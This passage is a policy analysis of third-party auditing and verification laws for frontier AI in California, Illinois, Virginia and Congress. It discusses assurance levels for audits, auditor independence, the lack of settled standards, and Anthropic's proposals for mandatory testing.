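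By the summer of 2026, the bill no longer included the certificates or the presumption. Instead, a new state commission would have published two tiers of standards, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for safety. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for a 1 July hearing, gives the text at that stage. In deciding whether to designate an IVO, the commission would have considered whether the organization was capable of "verifying that the AI system or model has achieved and will maintain" an appropriate level of risk.

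Probably no one could have done this for a frontier model. An IVO would have needed to know what level of risk was appropriate, and tests before release cannot show that serious failures are as rare as such a standard would probably require. Because the clause said "will maintain", an IVO would also have had to make predictions about a system that its developer might change the following week. The legislature removed this clause, the commission and the two tiers, but kept the name "independent verification organization". The final law is weaker, but its definition of an IVO more realistically describes what an outside assessor can do.

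The California Chamber of Commerce had objected to the commission, arguing that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law partly addresses this objection by relying on an existing agency and working groups.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that it creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, unregistered people may not sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors will therefore do compliance verification, while the defining skill of California's "verification organizations" is assessing risk.

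The roles of IVO and AI auditor overlap confusingly in SB 813. The bill defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, but under a later clause an IVO does not have to audit compliance to register. The agency will have to resolve this when it writes the rules.

### "Trust but verify" without inspectors

California already had a law on frontier models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), which requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), interprets SB 53 as a bargain. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. The phrase "trust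 but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), though President Reagan had made it famous decades earlier in his dealings with the Soviet Union.

Reagan's missile treaty let American inspectors live beside a Soviet factory, but SB 53 has no comparable provision. An earlier version would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the Attorney General, but the legislature removed this requirement. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without it, the state may be able to enforce the law only when violations are fairly egregious. This seems right, because officials can check whether a company has a framework on its website but can't easily tell whether it ran the tests described in the framework.

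Singer and colleagues are more hopeful, mainly because they value SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. They think California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", which is roughly what SB 813 is meant to do. But because SB 813 is voluntary, it gives the state no way to check a company that refuses to take part.

### Illinois, Congress and Virginia

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, follows the California and New York laws but also requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act covers developers of large frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate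 frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois auditors can see any materials they reasonably need. They must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. They must also disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The developer publishes a summary, and the Attorney General can see the full report. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

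The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the act as a move "from transparency to verification", which is accurate if "verification" means checking compliance. Another firm, DLA Piper (2026), calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. But the auditor mainly examines whether the company followed the law, and a company can comply and still have a dangerous model.

The companies write much of what they have to comply with. Suppose one developer's framework commits it to 12 named biology tests before each release, and it runs 11. Another commits only to "appropriate testing" and runs three. An auditor would probably have to report a deviation by the first developer and might find none by the second, although the first knows much more about its model. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a criticism of New York's similar law, warns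 that companies will write frameworks that minimise the risk of a bad compliance finding, which may do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would address part of this problem. The draft also uses the term "independent verification organization" (IVO), but for a different role. Large frontier developers would have to hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year to check their compliance with the act and assess whether their safety frameworks, governance and measures against risk were adequate. An IVO could then criticise the second developer for running only three tests, but it would need some standard of adequacy to do so consistently.

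Virginia's legislators were more cautious. The bill summarised in VPAP's *SB384* (2026) would have licensed IVOs, but the version they enacted only orders a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a state commission to consider, among other things, whether there are "identifiable and measurable metrics" for the level of risk. It is sensible to find this out before licensing anyone to measure risk, whereas California has created the title before identifying the standards.

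| Measure | Must developers accept an outside check? | What the checker would examine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | No outside checker required | Enacted in 2025 |
| California SB 813 | No | Risks, using methods the IVO proposes | Designation rules due by 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | Compliance with the act, and internal controls | Audits required from 1 January 2028 |
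| Great American AI Act | Yes, twice a year | Compliance, and whether safety measures are adequate | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| Virginia study act | No | Possibly adherence to best practices | Study due by 1 November 2026 |

### Four levels of assurance

A law may name the claim to be checked without specifying how thoroughly the auditor must check it. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose that every audit include an assurance level, a grade for how much confidence its conclusion deserves, given the auditor's access and what the auditor accepted without checking.

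They also distinguish two terms that SB 813 conflates. Verification is confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computation a training run used. Evaluation is measuring or analysing the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit can include both. By these definitions, an IVO's defining skill is evaluation.

| Level | Typical length and cost | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
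|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model, some internal documents, a few interviews | Most of what the company says | Yes |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, training and testing logs, decision records, staff in several departments | That the areas sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | By mid-2026, with investment |
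| 3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | All models, systems and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly in early 2027, with significant investment |
| 4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Everything, including hardware, with unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat and that well-studied cryptography is secure | Possibly in late 2027, with significant investment |

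Suppose a company claims that it tested a model for biological risks before release and that the result was below its limit. A level 1 auditor would read the company's account and run some tests of its own. A level 2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests, read the records of the decision to release, and confirm that the tested model was the one the public was using. A level 3 auditor would have watched the decision as it happened and have good evidence that the company had no undisclosed large training runs. Level 4 is for cases where outsiders think the company may be trying to deceive them and has the resources to do it well.

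METR's short review of Claude Mythos 5.1 would probably count as level 1 at best. Brundage and colleagues describe that level as the peak of current practice. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Levels 3 and 4 were out of reach in January 2026 for technical as well as organisational reasons. Auditors would have to know that they were seeing everything that mattered, and even a small omission could be serious, since someone could carry a model's parameters out of a data centre on a USB stick. They would also have to keep watching, because an engineer can turn off a safety filter in moments. The information they need is often what the company most wants to protect, and methods that let an auditor test a model without either side revealing its secrets had worked only on small models that were not in commercial use.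 An agreement between rival states on AI training faces much the same difficulties, and Brundage and colleagues call their top level "treaty-grade".

An assurance level measures confidence in a conclusion. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor, or could establish at level 4 that a company had followed a framework that required almost nothing. A buyer would therefore need to know the claim and the standard as well as the level.

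The scope of an audit can mislead people too. An auditor might be right that a company's public chatbot has good safeguards, while the company's own staff use a stronger model with fewer restrictions. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole company from an accurate finding about one part. They want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its hardware and how it makes decisions. SB 813's definition of an IVO refers to the risks of "an AI system or model", and nothing in the law would stop an IVO from examining only the chatbot.

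SB 813 does not require an IVO to give an assurance level. The agency could require one in its designation rules, so that buyers could distinguish a three-week review from a multi-year one.

### The case for auditing

Audits can reveal what outsiders would otherwise not know. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the example of a flight-booking system that American Airlines shared with other airlines in the 1980s. Auditors found that the program put American's flights at the top of the results even when they were longer or more expensive. A travel agent would have had trouble proving this from the screen.

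Some important facts about frontier AI are legitimately secret, such as how a company protects its model's parameters. An auditor can examine them in confidence and publish only a conclusion. Auditors can also contradict managers who are in a hurry to release a product. Brundage and colleagues write that British and American government testers have found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. They add that audits could give insurers the information to price AI risks and spare each customer its own investigation.

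These arguments are good, though many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI or promote outside assessment, and so have some interest in the conclusion. One works for Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813. The arguments support mandatory audits better than voluntary ones, because a careless developer is unlikely to volunteer, and paying for audits may put a careful one at a disadvantage.

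### Independence, standards and false confidence

The most obvious objection is that the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues accept this and say that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

Auditors in other fields often try not to get more than 10% or 15% of their fees from one client. That is difficult with so few frontier developers. An auditor with five of them as its only clients, all paying equal fees, would get 20% from each. Many people with the right expertise also own shares in these companies or used to work for them. An early version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version only bars them from seeking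 or accepting one while they are taking part in the audit.

Governments could partly address this objection by assigning the auditors and paying them from public funds or industry-wide fees. A public body could also inspect the auditors' work, as one does for the auditors of American public companies. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. California has adopted neither pooled funding nor assigned auditors, so the objection still applies there.

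Industry groups have focused on the lack of standards. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations wrote that "today's AI auditing ecosystem is virtually non-existent" and lacks both standard procedures and rules of professional conduct. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance argued that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. TechNet pointed to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that companies might face conflicting definitions of best practice.

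Brundage and colleagues agree that there are no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. But this is as much a reason to pass a law under which an agency looks for criteria as it is to wait. SB 813 requires the agency to consider existing standards, align with them where practicable, and let companies reuse audits done for similar requirements elsewhere. Audits are also voluntary, so the burden of conflicting rules should be small for now. The objection is stronger against Illinois, where auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" by 2028, because these are not yet settled for frontier AI.

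A third worry is that a weak audit could be worse than none if people rely on it. Companies may learn to satisfy the auditor's checklist without reducing the danger, or look for an auditor with an easier one. Findings can also go out of date within weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions each finding depends on, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. For example, a finding about one version of a chatbot might lapse when the developer gives the chatbot a new tool.

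California's law gives some protection against false confidence, because an audit is only "relevant" in court and a developer can't use one as a shield, as the first version of the bill would have allowed. But most people who rely on an audit will be customers, who will never see it tested in court. Much of the information they get will come from the name "independent verification organization", and "independent assessment organization" would have been more accurate.

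### Amodei's proposals for mandatory testing

In 2024 Anthropic argued that governments and companies should develop outside testing gradually, by building prototypes, because nobody knew what standards would be appropriate. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted binding rules. In an essay that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, he compares frontier models to airplanes and proposes that qualified third parties test the models for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government would block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet "high standards of safety".

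Anthropic published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. Developers would have to give an independent evaluator their unredacted risk reports and access to their most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims, especially about the overall level of risk. The public would learn much more than SB 813 requires an IVO to disclose. Evaluators would also have more freedom to publish than METR had with Mythos 5.1, because the restrictions would mainly protect confidential information.

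In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would also place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. Evaluators on site could notice changes that a three-week review would miss. Brundage and colleagues had suggested something similar as a simple way to monitor a company continuously, and noted that American regulators already work on site at the largest financial institutions and nuclear power plants. A nuclear inspector, however, has detailed technical rules to apply. Before an evaluator's findings could justify blocking an AI model, someone would have to decide how much risk is too much in each of Amodei's four areas and how to measure it.
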